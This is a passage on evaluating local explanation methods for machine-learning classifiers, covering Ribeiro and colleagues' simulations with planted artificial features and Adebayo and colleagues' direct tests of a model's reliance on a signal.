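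The reader then has to recognise the highlighted feature as a flaw. Crowd workers could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but few people could judge which shadows in an X-ray are relevant. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran 800 simulations in which a user chose between two random forests, one of which relied more on planted artificial features. The simulated user recognised every planted feature that appeared in an explanation, so this experiment also tested whether explanations can confirm a known flaw.

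Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular signal can test this without an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues sorted their models this way, adding the signal to images and counting how many changed class. This test measures the model's dependence on the signal directly and requires no choice of kernel or baseline. A local explanation is therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for proving that a flaw exists, and checking a false alarm takes only a few extra queries.
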